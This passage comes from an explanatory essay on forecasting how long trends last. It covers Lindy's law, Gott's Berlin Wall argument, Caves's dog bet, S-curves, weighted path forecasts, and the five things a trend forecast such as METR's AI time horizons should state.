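| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, the start of a faster trend in METR's time horizons | 3 years | 40% |
| October 2025, the start of faster progress at Anthropic | 0.6 years | 77% |

Some of these figures are compatible. The fast growth that began in 2025 could end while the slower growth that began in 2019 continues. But a forecaster has to say which one they predict will end, and someone who wants a high or low number can usually find a start date that gives it.

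"About as long again" is also ambiguous. The formula makes T the *median* remaining life, but *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might last, states the law for the *mean* remaining life. If the mean is T, the chance of surviving another s years is (T/(T + s))², and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% under the median version. The median version has an infinite mean because the chance of surviving another s years falls too slowly as s grows.

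### Gott's argument and Caves's reply

The formula goes back to J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so he was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's life. He therefore had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life, when its remaining time would fall from three times its age at the start to a third of its age at the end. This gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

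The same reasoning gives Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of lasting at least s more. The chance of being in the first fraction X of its life is X, and in that part its future is at least 1/X − 1 times as long as its past. Setting 1/X − 1 equal to s/T gives X = T/(T + s).

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts this argument only until the observer learns the thing's age. The right procedure then is to start from beliefs about how long such things last, rule out every lifespan shorter than the present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Gott's formula would give a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

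Caves also worked out that the beliefs needed to justify the formula amount to a hazard of 1/T per year, which falls as the trend ages. By contrast, a radioactive atom's hazard is the same at any age, and a person's rises in later life.

A falling hazard makes sense for a forecaster who doesn't know how fragile a trend is. Suppose the forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 50% a year. The average for the first year is 26%. If the trend survives that year, the average falls to 18%, and after five years it is under 4%. The average falls because a trend with a 50% hazard would probably have ended soon, so each year of survival makes it more likely that the hazard was 2% all along.

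In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old that it would not live to twice its current age. He gave Gott odds of 2 to 1, so by Gott's own formula Gott should have expected to win $3,000, but he declined. Caves (2008), in a follow-up also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet. He concludes that the formula is the best available guess when nobody can identify a relevant timescale, and that better information should otherwise replace it.

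Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the formula should work for a random dog. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. His 95% range for each leader's remaining time in office ran from 1/39 to 39 times the time already served. It was right in 295 of the 312 cases decided by 2003, or 94.55%.

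This is a hit rate, and it has the same weakness as Finley's. The top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom, so a range can easily be right without being useful. For example, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott used the formula to predict that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott then narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, using the rules on elections and term limits and the records of earlier presidents. Clinton left 2,795 days later, so both ranges were right, but the narrower one was much more informative. Gott agrees that such data can improve on the formula, and recommends the formula mainly where no data exist.

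He also wouldn't use it at a wedding, because guests are there to see the beginning of a marriage, not a random moment in it. Forecasters of trends are often in a similar position, because people tend to start arguing about a trend when it has just become impressive or seems to be faltering, rather than at a random moment.

### Why S-curves fit the law badly

Growth towards a ceiling usually has a timescale that a forecaster can identify. Suppose an outbreak in a town of 100,000 people started with one case and has doubled every week for 14 weeks, reaching about 16,000 cases. Under Lindy's law, it has a 50% chance of doubling every week for another 14 weeks, which would take it to 268 million cases. But the town has too few people for even three more doublings. Under Lindy's law, the doubling becomes less likely to stop in any given week the longer it has lasted, even though each doubling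 on a real S-curve leaves less room for growth.

Sandberg and colleagues also warn about applying Gott's argument to the level of a series instead of its age. This would require the current level to be equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the ceiling. But an S-curve spends most of its time near one or the other, so an observer at a random time is least likely to find it near the halfway level. A logistic curve takes 6.8 times its initial doubling time to go from 0.1% to 10% of its ceiling, but only 1.2 times to go from 40% to 60%.

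They accept that the argument can apply to the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known, but refer readers to Caves's objections. Lindy's law thus gives a reasonable first guess at when a poorly understood trend will bend, but not at how high it will go. Any credible estimate of the ceiling should replace it.

### A forecast with weights

A hazard alone isn't enough to forecast a level. To forecast the level, a forecaster can describe several possible paths and give each a weight. Suppose a company has 100 customers, and the number has been doubling every year. Its counts are typically off by 15%, so the past data fit several paths about equally well. The weights in the first column are illustrative, and a real forecaster would base them on comparable companies.

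| Path | Weight now | Customers in one year | Customers in four years | Weight after a count of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up to a tripling every year | 10% | 300 | 8,100 | under 0.1% |
| Doubling continues | 60% | 200 | 1,600 | 47% |
| Logistic growth towards a ceiling of 400 | 30% | 160 | 337 | 53% |

The weighted average for four years ahead is about 1,870 customers. None of the paths gives that number, and nearly half of it comes from the path with a weight of 10%. A damped trend also reduces several possible futures to one number. Publishing the paths and their weights is more informative.

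A year later the company has 165 customers. With errors of 15%, the relative likelihood of that count is 0.98 on the logistic path, 0.44 on continued doubling and 0.0004 on tripling, where 1 would be a perfect match. Multiplying each likelihood by the path's weight gives 0.294, 0.264 and almost nothing. Dividing each product by their sum gives the new weights in the last column, and the average forecast for the same date falls by half, to about 930.

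The first count therefore raised the probability of a slowdown from 30% to 53%. For the second year, doubling predicts a count of 400 and the logistic path predicts 229. If the count is 250, the probability of a slowdown rises to 99%, assuming that the errors in the two counts are independent. The second count is much more informative because the two predictions are further apart by then.

Lerch and colleagues note that, under any proper score, a mixture of the true forecast and a wrong one has a better expected score than the wrong one alone. The logarithmic score also limits how much a forecaster can lose by hedging. If the true path starts with a weight of 30%, the mixture's total score can never fall more than ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, below that of a forecaster who was certain of the true path from the start. Over the two counts in the example, the mixture scores 1.2 below the logistic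 path, while a forecaster who was certain of continued doubling scores 5.5 below it.

This protection covers only the paths on the list. If the customers had stopped growing at 100, or started leaving, all three paths would have done badly, and updating the weights would only have favored the least bad of them.

### What a trend forecast should state

Nobody can fairly score a forecast that is only a line on a chart. The forecaster should publish five things with the line, each illustrated here with the example of the company with 100 customers.

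- The lead time in doublings. "Four years ahead" sounds modest, but for this company it means four doublings at the current rate.
- The assumed ceiling, even if it is only a rough upper limit. If there are only 5,000 possible customers, the path that reaches 8,100 is impossible, and the forecaster should have noticed before giving it a weight.
- The break hazard, per year and over the whole lead time. A hazard of 10% a year sounds small, but it adds up to a 34% chance of a break within four years.
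- What would count as a break, with a threshold and a measurement period.
- The simple rule that the forecast has to beat.

Forecasters most often leave out the fourth item. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR commits to exponential growth and a doubling time in its forecasts of AI time horizons, but doesn't say what observation would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. Von Foerster's population formula was better in this respect because it gave a date.

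For the company, the forecaster might define a downward break as average growth below 1.7-fold a year over two years. If counts are typically off by 15%, this test would give a false alarm 6% of the time if the doubling continued, and would miss the logistic slowdown 13% of the time. A lower threshold would give fewer false alarms but more misses. The forecaster has to choose the threshold before the data arrive.

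The definition should also cover pauses. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a follow-up to his essay on sigmoids, Alexander expects that if current methods of improving AI hit a wall, companies will spend a few months finding new ones and progress will then resume at the old pace. Unless forecasters agree on a definition in advance, both sides could claim that such a pause proved them right. Those who predicted an end could count any flat half-year as a break, while those who predicted continuation could count only lasting changes in the growth rate.

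The rule a forecast should beat depends on what it predicts. A forecast of a level should be more accurate than both the extrapolation rule and a forecast of no change, over the same lead time and on every date, with the measure of error chosen beforehand. A forecast of a break should score better than a constant hazard estimated from comparable trends. That hazard also has to be set in advance, since 10% did best in the ten-year example only because the trend happened to end in year 10.
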